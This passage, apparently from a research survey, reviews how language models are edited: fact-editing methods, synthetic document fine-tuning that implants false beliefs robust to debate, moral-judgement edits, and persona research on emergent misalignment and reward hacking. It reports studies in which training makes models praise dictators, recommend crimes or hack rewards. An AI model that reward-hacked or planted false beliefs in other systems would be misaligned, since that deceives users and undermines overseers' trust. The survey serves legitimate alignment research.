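The result holds in several other settings. On the Compositionality I questions in RippleEdits, accuracy was 49 to 63 percent with LEGIBLE and 26 to 30 percent with fine-tuning. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, accuracy was 78 percent with LEGIBLE, 38 percent with fine-tuning and 61 percent without editing. Shi also used the benchmark on which Balesni and colleagues had described the two-hop curse. It links fictional people to real places and objects, and models learn 20 such facts at a time.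 Llama-3-8B answered 17 percent of the two-hop questions correctly after fine-tuning and 49 percent after LEGIBLE. It answered 67 percent correctly when the question named the real entity directly.

LEGIBLE is much less precise than AlphaEdit. After a LEGIBLE edit to Qwen2.5-7B, 66 percent of facts with the same relation and a different subject survived, compared with 42 percent after fine-tuning and 98 percent after AlphaEdit. In Llama-3-8B, only 46 percent survived a LEGIBLE edit. In a smaller test on Qwen2.5-7B, protecting 30 people instead of three raised the figure from 64 to 80 percent, with no clear loss of accuracy on two-hop questions. Shi also tested each edit separately, except on Balesni's benchmark. Testing edits separately avoids the damage that accumulates over thousands of edits to the same weights.

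Asking about an edited fact in another language would help test whether the edit changed information about an entity or mainly promoted a word. Suppose an editor changes Liv's citizenship to Japan in English, then asks about it in French. Her name is spelled the same way, so the question should still reach the weights edited at her name. If the edit gave the model a representation of Japan that it uses in both languages, the model should answer "Japon". If the edit mainly promoted the English word, the model might answer "Japan" or give the old country. A question with her name in Japanese characters would be harder, because it also tests whether the model has linked the two spellings. But a failure could also mean that the training data included little French or Japanese text about her, so an experimenter would first have to check that the model could give her original citizenship in each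 language tested.

### Wrong layers or too little practice

In July 2026, Dai, Rao and colleagues offered a different diagnosis in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. They taught six models biomedical and academic facts, almost none of which the models already knew. The models recalled 97 to almost 100 percent of the facts but answered only 5 to 18 percent of the questions that required chaining two of them. Dai and colleagues call this difference the knowing-using gap.

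The researchers tested whether the missing information was present in the wrong layers. While a model processed a question, they copied the hidden state of the entity named in the question from one layer to another, much as Biran and colleagues did with back-patching. With the most effective layers, accuracy rose to between 18 and 54 percent. In the three Qwen2.5 models tested on biomedical facts, it rose from 8–12 percent to 44–54 percent, while patches from unrelated facts gave 15–19 percent. These figures are upper limits because the researchers chose the layers based on which ones recovered the answers.

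The useful hidden states came from either early or late layers, but they helped only when inserted into the middle layers. Dai and colleagues argue that fine-tuning stores a fact wherever it most easily produces the direct answer. Once the model gives that answer reliably, the loss is close to zero, so further training does little to make the information available elsewhere. In some of their runs, the information later spread to the middle layers, and the model then began to answer the chained question.

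Their remedy, layer-wise representation self-distillation (LRSD), trains the entity's hidden state in a middle layer to resemble its hidden state in a later layer. It nearly doubled accuracy on chained questions in two Qwen2.5 models and raised it by about 20 percent in two Llama models. In Shi's tests, however, LRSD correctly answered only 11 to 25 percent of the currency-type questions, fewer than fine-tuning did. It also damaged other knowledge, and Llama-3-8B retained just 7 percent of unrelated facts.

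In both diagnoses, fine-tuning leaves the middle layers without something they need. Dai and colleagues argue that the model already has the right representation but needs to move it to another layer, whereas Shi argues that fine-tuning never produced the right representation of the new object. Shi's control experiments support the second view for edits like Liv's, because moving the hidden state towards something that promotes the right word didn't help.

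The studies also set the models different tasks. Dai and colleagues' models had to learn both facts in the chain, whereas Shi's already knew one of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' experiments with small models suggest that this matters, since a model that had seen a fact only by itself could use it as the first step of a question but not as the second. Dai and colleagues' models may have had the same difficulty. LEGIBLE also needs a good existing representation to copy, which the model has for Japan but probably not for a protein it has just learned about.

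Another view is that models fail because they haven't been trained to reason with the new fact. CaKE provides this training with examples that attach temporary properties to entities, such as "Japan is colored green. The capital city of the country colored ...", for the model to complete. Because the colours are arbitrary, the examples can make the model use an entity in an intermediate step without revealing the answers to the test questions.

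Yao and colleagues based this design on a study of unedited models. In successful answers, the bridge entity reached the last token of the prompt in time for the second lookup. In many failures, it never arrived or arrived without triggering the lookup. Replacing the entity at the last token changed the answer to match in 85 percent of cases in Llama 3 8B and 97 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. The practice examples are meant to make the model route a new fact as it does in successful answers.

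CaKE's large lead over other editors on MQuAKE came from questions whose answers had already appeared in its training text, so it is weaker evidence for this approach than it seems. When Shi separated the two question types, CaKE scored 27 to 34 percent on the currency type, no better than fine-tuning with paraphrases. Other kinds of practice helped slightly. Models scored 34 to 38 percent when Shi used a method from a 2026 study by Gao and colleagues, in which they write their own multi-hop questions about the new object and learn from the answers they give with the new fact in the prompt.

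PropMEND, a 2025 method, instead trains a separate network to produce weight changes that carry over to related facts. Shi tested LEGIBLE on PropMEND's benchmark, where a fictional subject has relations to three real entities. Accuracy rose from 8 to 34 percent on one part and from 4 to 21 percent on a part designed to be less familiar, so most answers were still wrong.

The case against reasoning data rests mainly on one single-author study that proposed a competing method, and on models with at most 14 billion parameters. It also covers only answers given without written reasoning. A model that writes out the intermediate step only has to state the new fact, which fine-tuned models do almost perfectly.

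### Failed edits and shared representations

Suppose that after an edit the model still says that Liv's country uses the krone. This would happen if the model stored the facts as separate associations, but Shi's patching results show that it can also happen in a model with a shared representation of Japan. The patched hidden state came from "This is about Japan", which mentions neither Liv nor currencies, and the later layers could often use it to retrieve the yen. The edit had failed to connect Liv's citizenship to a representation the model already had.

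A wrong answer to the founder question could similarly have two causes. The model may have retrieved Norway from weights that the editor didn't change, or, because of the reversal curse, it may never have been able to identify Liv from the description. Researchers can rule out the second explanation by checking that the model answered correctly before the edit, as Cohen and colleagues did.

Shi demonstrated sharing for the object of the edited fact. Many routes can lead to one usable representation of Japan, but this doesn't show that Liv's citizenship, birthplace and profession all depend on one representation of her. LEGIBLE doesn't test whether they do, because it trains the phrase "the country of citizenship of Liv Aronsen" and not her name alone.

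Even facts from pretraining often lack this connection. Shi used LEGIBLE to write the original, true first fact of each of the 213 chains into Qwen2.5-7B again, which added no new information. Each test question then went through the intermediate entity to a relation not used in the training. Accuracy rose from 75 to 89 percent, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same true statements lowered it to 57 percent. The unedited model already contained both facts needed for every question, so its failures, like those of the edited models, didn't come from missing knowledge.

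## Editing beliefs by training on documents

Most tests of edited facts have a single right answer. For example, if Liv Aronsen is a Japanese citizen, her country uses the yen. A change of belief should also raise or lower the probability of claims that the new belief doesn't strictly imply, such as that she speaks Japanese. The model's confidence in the new belief should match the strength of the evidence, and the model should keep the belief when someone argues against it. Philosophers call the study of such changes belief revision, and their usual standard is Bayesian, meaning that a rational agent gives each claim a probability and updates all the probabilities together when new evidence arrives.

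### Edits without a right answer

For many edits, nobody can say what the right consequences are. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, so a researcher can't say how the edited model should complete "Obama's nationality is". Simple edits can have the same problem. Learning that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't imply any particular new address.

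How a model should respond to an edit also depends on who is making the claim, but an edit is usually a single sentence with no source. A model should probably accept a change of citizenship from an official register and doubt the same claim from a stranger in a chat. Edits to central beliefs would be the hardest test of an editing method, but their correct results are also the least well defined. If a model is edited to believe that the moon is made of cheese, it is unclear whether it should also believe that the Apollo missions brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

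This objection doesn't apply to the yen, which follows from Liv's new citizenship with near certainty. It applies to the looser consequences, and for those Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answer. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about entities from Wikidata, with some properties depending on others. For example, a person's birthplace affected their probable citizenship. They trained a transformer with 83 million parameters on these sentences and fitted a Bayesian model to the same text. For citizenship, the Bayesian model calculates

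P(citizen of c) = sum over places b of P(citizen of c | born in b) × P(born in b)

Suppose that after an edit, a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to Liv having been born in Osaka and 0.05 to Bergen. If 90 percent of people born in Osaka and 2 percent of those born in Bergen are Japanese citizens, the probability that she is a Japanese citizen should become 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.86.

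The researchers edited the transformer by fine-tuning it on one fact at a time. These are the results for edits that should have changed the answer to a dependent question, with each answer scored against the Bayesian model's:

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The edited relation for another subject | 91% | 90% |
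| The dependent relation for another subject | 98% | 98% |

The edits were local and almost never changed the transformer's beliefs about their probable consequences. On these dependent facts, the average gap between the transformer's probabilities and the Bayesian ones grew from 0.34 to 0.59.

The network was tiny, and Hase and colleagues tried only one editing method. Their standard, a Bayesian model, is also harsh because it infers a person's citizenship only from their birthplace, although the training text also states many people's citizenship directly. A network that keeps an answer that appeared many times in its training text is not obviously irrational.

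### Whether there are beliefs to edit

Hase and colleagues also question whether language models have beliefs that an editor could change. A model trained on text by millions of authors may be closer to a simulator, which imitates different speakers in different contexts. An edit might then change what one imitated speaker says about Liv but not what another says. Or the model may be more like a database, with no tendency to keep its contents consistent.

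Even if a model has beliefs, its training may never have taught it to revise them. Pretraining uses a fixed body of text, so it never requires the model to work out what else changes when a fact does. If the model never learned to revise its beliefs, there is little reason to expect it to do so after a few training steps towards the word "Japan".

Confidence is also a problem because a model can express it in two ways. It can assign "Japan" a probability of 80 percent, or it can write "Japan, I am 80 percent sure". Raising the assigned probability to 95 percent does not necessarily change the confidence the model states in its text.

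However, later training rewards models for true and consistent answers, which pushes them towards one set of claims. Hase and colleagues accept this but say that nobody knows how strong this effect is. Most experimenters avoid the question by defining a model's belief in a claim as the extent to which it acts as if the claim were true.

### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) provides much of the context that a bare edit lacks. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. For Liv, the context could be that she moved to Tokyo, gave up her Norwegian passport and now appears in concert programmes as a Japanese violinist. The description settles some questions that a single sentence leaves open, such as whether a year is still the same length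 if gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

A language model then lists types of document that could mention the claim, such as news reports, textbooks and academic papers. It proposes specific documents of each type, writes them, then criticises and revises them. The documents take the claim for granted; for example, a review of one of Liv's concerts might mention her nationality only in passing.

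The last step is ordinary next-token training on a mix of the documents and an equal number of normal web pages. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 of each to train a low-rank adapter for Llama 3.3 70B. The synthetic documents were about 500 tokens long, and a set for one claim cost about $80 to generate. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a related approach that transfers what a model learned in continued pretraining to a version that has already been post-trained.

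Each synthetic document also begins with a short tag, which the model gets as input but isn't trained to predict. Without the tag and the web pages, the model brings up the claim where it doesn't belong. A model trained on a false story about a drug for the nerve disease ALS might mention the drug to someone asking about careers in health policy. Adding the tag and the web pages greatly reduced this spillover but did not eliminate it.

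### Measuring the depth of a belief

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like real knowledge. They tested 24 false claims in four groups. The first group concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, and the second concerned earlier events. The third consisted of technical claims that sound plausible, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. Claims in the fourth contradicted basic knowledge, as the claim about gravity does.

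The first measure, generality, is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. After training on the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model had to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer fitted that claim or the truth.

SDF and prompting both did well on these tasks, except that the least plausible claims often didn't affect practical tasks. The prompt was the best of 20 that Claude wrote for each claim. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often changing one aspect of a claim but not the others. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, because it replaces one object with another, so the researchers had to break each universe context into dozens of separate edits. But adding more paraphrases of each edit didn't reliably help.

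The researchers challenged claims that models had learned through SDF or read in a prompt. They told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Models trained on documents mostly continued to assert the claim, and some cited details from the universe context when arguing for it, while models that had only read it in a prompt often abandoned it. In Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning didn't consistently weaken the claims.

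The exceptions were mostly claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability a model gave to a claim before training explained about 60 percent of the variation in how well SDF worked. A violinist's change of citizenship is plausible, so it should be fairly easy to implant.

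For the third measure, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to separate ordinary true statements from false ones and applied it to the implanted claims. After either SDF or prompting, the probe classified most of the false claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Passing this test is weak evidence of belief, since the prompted models also passed it but then abandoned the claims in debate.

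A stricter probe looked for any direction in the hidden state that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims into Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 facts that the model had already learned. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics at a time and tested it on the remaining one. It identified most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claims the probe identified, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that difference.

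### What the depth tests miss

A belief can pass the behavioural tests and still not affect later learning as a real one would. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this with reward hacking, in which a model scores highly by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of solving it. Models that learn to do this can then misbehave in unrelated situations. Describing the hacking as acceptable in the training prompt prevents this, so Jose and Stastny asked whether training on documents beforehand could have the same effect.

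Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favourably, used the idea in related tasks and defended it in debate. But after learning to hack on faulty coding problems, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 in separate runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

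Documents linking reward hacking to particular ethical positions did steer later training as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add a new association but does not easily override an old one, in this case the one between hacking and bad behaviour. But the claim that hacking is acceptable is partly a value judgement, so the result may not apply to plain facts like Liv's citizenship.

SDF can also damage knowledge unrelated to the claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) asked models whether various entities were real or fictional. Models trained on documents about a single false claim became worse at telling the two apart, though their scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests hardly changed.

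### Spread to neighbouring beliefs

If a new dwarf planet was discovered in 2024, school science lessons are somewhat more likely to have changed in 2025. One set of experiments on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters used a probe to test whether SDF shifts such neighbouring claims. The probe scores a hidden state a as

belief = σ(w · a), where w = average for true statements − average for false statements

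The function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Three false claims, all contrary to basic knowledge, each had 20 neighbours that the claim should make more likely. The average changes were:

| False claim | Claim itself, 3B | Neighbours, 3B | Claim itself, 8B | Neighbours, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| A new dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
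| Results in mathematics depend on location | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

In the smaller model, the neighbouring claims moved in the right direction every time, but some unrelated claims also moved when they shouldn't have. In the larger model, unrelated claims stayed mostly unchanged, but the neighbours clearly moved in only one case out of three. There seems to be a tradeoff between precision and propagation, as with many weight edits.

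The most firmly held neighbours moved the most. Those that began near 0 rose the most, and negations that began near 1 fell the most. Some of this is arithmetic, since a score near 1 has little room to rise. But unrelated claims showed no such pattern, so arithmetic is probably not the whole explanation. The result is compatible with Slocum and colleagues' finding that implausible claims are hard to implant, because that finding concerns the claim in the documents, not its neighbours.

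Training on false claims also narrowed the gap between the average scores for obvious truths and obvious falsehoods. In the larger model, the gap fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on everyday dialogues left it unchanged, but training on a set of mathematical reasoning problems lowered it to 0.75, so an unfamiliar kind of text may be enough to narrow it.

The probe's scores may reflect how plausible a statement sounds more than whether the model believes it. Before any training, the probe gave the invented dwarf planet a score of 0.94 in the smaller model.

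### Why varied documents might work

One hypothesis is that varied documents succeed because they change how the model represents the entity, not just one answer about it. Forty thousand documents would present Liv as the subject of some sentences and the object of others, by name and by description. Changing one representation that every context uses might be the easiest way to make the model predict all this text.

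Slocum and colleagues' comparison gives this some support. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts had generated them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. Greater variety had little effect on how well the models answered direct questions, but it substantially improved their answers about indirect consequences. Whether the documents cited credible people and institutions made little difference, although a careful Bayesian would give credible sources more weight.

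The same result could also occur because the documents state the claim's implications directly. The universe context already includes some of them, and a more varied set of documents will probably mention more. A model could then answer a question about bakery budgets because it had read about ovens wearing out faster. Many of the tests also let the model write out its reasoning, so it can reach the right answer without any change to its representation of the entity.

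### Why more text may not be enough

Adding paraphrases and examples of reasoning to the training data has helped very little when models have to answer immediately. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, each question about an invented fact appeared in 30 wordings. The training data also included two-hop questions about 450 pairs of facts, answered both with and without written reasoning. The models still couldn't combine two newly learned facts without writing out the steps.

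Shi's experiments are closer to Liv's case because the models already knew the second fact. Even so, six paraphrases or CaKE's reasoning examples left accuracy at about 30 percent. Shi also tested BRACE, a 2026 method that comes closer to the hypothesis. It describes the new object in every training sentence, as in "the Japanese automotive manufacturer Toyota", and repeats such descriptions in facts the model already knows. BRACE raised accuracy only to 36 or 37 percent. With BRACE, the hidden state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 42 to 48 percent of the reading window, compared with 46 to 51 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Richer descriptions of an entity evidently don't necessarily change the representation that later layers read.

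These results count against the hypothesis but don't refute it for SDF, because seven sentences about Liv are a very different training set from 20 million tokens.

### Training with background stories

Methods that train on background stories fall between these two extremes. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, embed each new fact in a short narrative that explains how it came about. The model proposes related facts it already knows and writes questions that combine them with the new one. A copy of the model that has the story in its prompt, the teacher, answers these questions. The model being edited, the student, learns to give the same answers, usually without seeing the story:

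loss = KL( teacher's answer given story and question ‖ student's answer given question )

KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B correctly answered multi-hop questions after different kinds of training:

| Method | Realistic changes, immediate answer | Invented changes, immediate answer | Invented changes, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
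| AlphaEdit | 4.3% | 17.6% | 14.2% |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 86.5% | 23.7% | 27.1% |
| Stories, direct questions | 88.7% | 36.0% | 41.8% |
| Stories, multi-hop questions | 93.8% | 89.0% | 43.6% |

For invented changes, immediate answers improved most on multi-hop questions. This seems to conflict with Shi's test of the same approach, which raised accuracy to only 34 to 38 percent. But Shi gave the teacher the bare fact instead of a story, used much smaller models with about five questions per edit, and counted only questions whose answer isn't the new object. Gao and colleagues' scores combine those questions with ones whose answer is the new object. Their realistic changes mostly introduce fictional officials and executives, about whom the model has no older facts. The answer to many questions about these changes is probably the new person's name, which would explain why simple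 fine-tuning already does so well on them.

Replacing the stories with single statements lowered both the student's recall of the new facts and its ability to use them, probably because of how the teacher reasoned in the training data. When the teacher had only a bare statement, it sometimes noted that the user wanted it to use a claim that conflicts with reality, and the student learned to treat the fact as a temporary assumption.

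Similarly, when students trained only on final answers had to reason in writing, their accuracy on invented changes fell from 89.0 to 43.6 percent. In one case, the student recalled Harry Thaw's new spouse, labelled the marriage fictional and went back to the old answer. Training on the teacher's written reasoning as well brought accuracy to 83.0 percent. In these failures, the model doesn't accept the claim, so a story may work by making the claim believable without changing the entity's representation. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) uses stories this way. It generates a news article for each edit that explains why the fact changed, so that the teacher doesn't fall back on what it learned earlier when reasoning.

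Sutradhar and Roger's main experiment supports this reading. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by a prompt stating its claim. They then put new false claims in the prompt and measured how often the model acted on them without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this rose from 9 percent before training to 65 percent with 100 training claims and 86 percent with 10,000. On questions about consequences, the model's results were often close to those of a model trained on documents about that particular claim.

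The weights contained nothing about these new claims, so the claims can't have influenced related answers by changing how the weights store the entity. The model had learned a general habit of treating stated claims as true. Its belief in them was less stable than under ordinary SDF when a user pushed back, which suggests that resistance to challenge depends more on having the claim in the weights.

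### The measurement that would decide

Neither Slocum and colleagues' truth probes nor Gao and colleagues' accuracy scores can settle the question. A truth probe tests whether the model represents a statement as true, not which country it represents when it processes "the country of citizenship of Liv Aronsen". Shi's measurements do test this, and an experimenter could apply them to models trained on documents.

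The experiment would train several models on the same number of tokens about Liv's new citizenship but vary the training text, from paraphrases of one statement to documents of many kinds. The models would have to answer immediately, and none of the documents could contain the answers. The experimenter would check whether each model's hidden state at the end of the description is closer to Japan or to Norway throughout the reading window. Patching in the unedited model's representation of Japan would then show how much accuracy each model still lacked.

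If the hypothesis is right, greater variety should both bring the hidden state closer to Japan and raise accuracy, and the patch should add little. If documents instead work by stating consequences or making the claim believable, the hidden state could stay near Norway. The model would then fail on consequences the documents never mention, and the patch would still help a lot.

A second patch could test the representation of Liv. The experimenter would copy the hidden state at the end of her name from the trained model into the unedited one, then ask about her citizenship, her country's currency and her birthplace. Answers of Japan, the yen and Bergen would mean that the documents had changed a representation that several questions use. If the unedited model still answered Norway, the change would probably be in the later weights that look up her citizenship. The experimenter would first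 need to copy the hidden state of someone the documents never mentioned and check that the unedited model answers normally about that person, since training may have altered how the model encodes people in general.

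## Editing values and character traits

Editing a value, such as how strongly a chat assistant objects to cheating, should change what the assistant does, including in situations that no training example describes, whereas editing Liv Aronsen's citizenship changes what a model says about her. A value edit might also have unintended effects. An assistant that becomes more tolerant of cheating could become less honest with its users, or it could stay the same in every other respect.

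One hypothesis is that a model represents values the way it represents facts about a person, with the assistant as a character and honesty, kindness and ambition as attributes bound to it. *A Case for Model Persona Research* describes such characters, or personas, as bundles of traits that are correlated in the training text. The alternative is that a model has many largely unrelated dispositions that it learned in different contexts.

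The simplest version of the character hypothesis makes a precise prediction. Suppose a vector z represents the assistant, and the model reads trait A from z along a direction a and trait B along a direction b. If training on A moves z by a step of size η along a, then

change in B = η (a · b)

When traits A and B have similar directions, they rise together, and training on B would change A by the same amount. If the traits are separate, changing A should leave B the same unless the training data or the edited weights also affect B.

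| After an edit to one value | One represented character | Separate dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions about it | Change too | May stay the same |
| Tasks that never mention it | Change too | Mostly stay the same |
| The assistant's other values | Related ones shift | Mostly stay the same |
| Other characters the model writes | Stay the same | May change, if nothing ties the disposition to the assistant |

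If a model represents one character, a single edit could improve or damage many kinds of behaviour at once. Separate dispositions would be safer to edit, but an editor would need to make a separate change for each situation.

### Editing one moral judgement

Researchers can apply fact editors to moral judgements by writing each judgement in the same form as a fact. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) introduced a benchmark of more than 1,200 such edits. In one, the subject is the action "cheating on an exam", the relation is a verb such as "illustrates", and the object changes from "dishonesty" to "creativity". Many of the new judgements are deliberately odd, because an editor that can move a model away from a conventional judgement should also be able to make more useful changes.

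GPT-4 generated most of the benchmark, with 300 specific actions for each of four ethical theories. Each edit comes with ten rewordings of the action, ten rewordings of the verb, and ten prompts about other actions that still deserve the original judgement. These are the average scores for GPT-2 XL, where 1 means that the model always gave the new judgement:

| Method | Edited prompt | Reworded action | Reworded verb |
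|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Low-rank adaptation | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

SERAC and IKE edit a model's behavior without changing its weights. SERAC sends relevant questions to a second model, and IKE adds examples of the edit to the prompt.

ROME's low score for reworded actions probably comes from the rewording and has little to do with morality. A reworded action produces a different key, so it may receive only a fraction of the edit. Paraphrases of a factual question usually keep the person's name, but actions have no names. Rewording "cheating on an exam" is therefore more like replacing "Liv Aronsen" with "the founder of the Havn Quartet", and editors of this kind also fail on that. Some rewordings, such as "committing academic dishonesty" in the examples for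 cheating, are also hard because they contain the judgement that the edit is meant to remove.

Ripa and Davies suggest that low-rank adaptation did best because moral reasoning is spread more widely through a model than factual knowledge. The comparison doesn't establish this, because fine-tuning many layers also beats early-layer editors on factual questions that describe the subject instead of naming it.

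The locality results show little, and Ripa and Davies call their locality test limited. Every method got a perfect score on the first measure, which checked whether the model's answers to the prompts about other actions stayed the same. Ripa and Davies replaced it with the absolute change in a word's probability, which averaged less than 0.003 for every method. But the change would also be tiny if the model had given the word almost no probability before the edit. In two of the four theories, GPT-2 XL hardly preferred the original judgement to its replacement before the edit, so some edits may not have reversed a clear preference.

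The 2024 experiments used models that were already old. ROME did better on reworded actions in Llama-2-7b than in GPT-2 XL, scoring 0.47 instead of 0.30 on a smaller set of broad actions. When MEMIT made 300 edits at once, it scored 0.93 on the edited prompts but only 0.26 on reworded actions. The benchmark also tests only how a model completes a sentence about cheating, not whether it would help someone cheat.

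### How models represent moral concepts

Models do have internal directions for moral concepts. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for five of them in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The five come from a theory in psychology that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each one, the researchers calculated a direction from short scenarios:

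v_care = average hidden state for care scenarios − average hidden state for the other scenarios

They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. About half of the seven models were base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't had the post-training that turns them into assistants. In all seven, each of the five directions separated the moral posts from a baseline of ordinary social norms with a score above 0.55. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1, so some of the differences may have been small.

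Post-training changed these directions but didn't create them, and its effects varied between model families. For example, it made care much easier to separate in Llama-3.1-8B but made all five concerns harder to separate in Qwen2.5-7B.

Adding one of the directions to a model's hidden state changed its answers to a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the score rose or fell roughly in proportion to the amount added. Answers about political ideology and general human values also shifted, in ways that match known correlations in people.

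The evidence fits neither hypothesis fully. The five concerns have separable directions, but steering with one also changes answers on other subjects. The evidence also doesn't address binding. A model needs a concept of cruelty to understand a story about a cruel king, but having that concept doesn't make the assistant cruel. Similarly, the care direction could represent what a text is about without representing what the assistant cares about. Adding it may make care more prominent in any answer, whoever is supposed to be speaking.

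### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, 2026) sets out the character hypothesis in detail. On this account, a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, because predicting a novel or a forum discussion requires some model of the people in it. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. According to the paper, the effect of a training example with input x and output y can be predicted by asking "What sort of character would say y in response to x?", because the Assistant will become more like that character.

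Their main evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In the original experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws without mentioning them. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of such replies depends heavily on the questions. It was 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a set of 48 the researchers had fixed in advance.

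The persona selection model explains this as an inference about character. Someone who secretly inserts security flaws is more likely than most people to be malicious, and a malicious character also gives bad answers about other things. In the strongest version of the idea, training works like Bayesian updating:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)ⁿ

Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious character is twice as likely as a helpful one to write each insecure program. After ten examples, the odds are 1,024 to 1,000, or about even. If the user's prompt asks for insecure code, a helpful character is just as likely as a malicious one to write it, so the odds don't change. This matches a known remedy, inoculation prompting, in which explicitly asking for the insecure code during training prevents the broad misalignment. Marks and colleagues think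 the strict Bayesian version is probably too strong, because models do learn some new things in post-training.

A model can also make this inference by combining clues that are harmless individually. In a 2026 podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the AI researcher Owain Evans described training a model on preferences, such as a favourite soup or composer, that together pointed to Adolf Hitler. After training, the model began to identify as him.

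In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models and found that a "toxic persona" feature most strongly controls the effect. According to Marks and colleagues, the same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

Nadaf looked for such a representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model processed the same response twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. Since the response was identical, the difference between the hidden states had to come from the description of the speaker. Across four unrelated subjects, the main directions of this difference had an overlap of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

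Removing these directions from the hidden states throughout a harmful fine-tune lowered the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned. This is the closest thing to a shared slot for character in any of these studies, because one small set of directions affected answers on many subjects. But removing them also prevented the model from learning to give the narrow kind of bad advice in the training data, so the experiment didn't show that a model can learn that behaviour without it spreading to other subjects.

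Nadaf also trained the model on insecure code and on the same code presented as teaching material. The persona selection model predicts much less misalignment from the teaching version, as in Betley and colleagues' experiment. Nadaf did not find this difference, and if anything the teaching version was worse, with 4.5 to 8.0 percent of answers misaligned, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 percent for the insecure code without that framing.

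Training also does not always select the character one would expect. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one version of a model to prefer sports teams from the coasts of the United States and another to prefer teams from the South. He expected the coastal version to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative. The political answers of both versions changed substantially, but in similar ways and with no clear lean in either direction. Training on a preference seems able to change a model's opinions without the preference determining how they change.

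### Spillover among 24 traits

To separate the effect of a trait from the effect of training, researchers need to train many traits and measure all of them each time. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, did this in October 2026 for 24 traits, including honesty, cooperation, sycophancy, power-seeking and self-preservation. They tried to increase each trait in four ways:

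- a system prompt that asks for it
- eight examples of it in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers
- reinforcement learning, with another model's rating of the trait as the reward

The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Only Qwen3.5-9B went through all four methods. A judge model rated the answers from 0 to 100 on each trait, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale that gives more weight to changes near the ends:

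score = average of log( (rating + 0.5) / (100.5 − rating) ), divided by the trait's standard deviation

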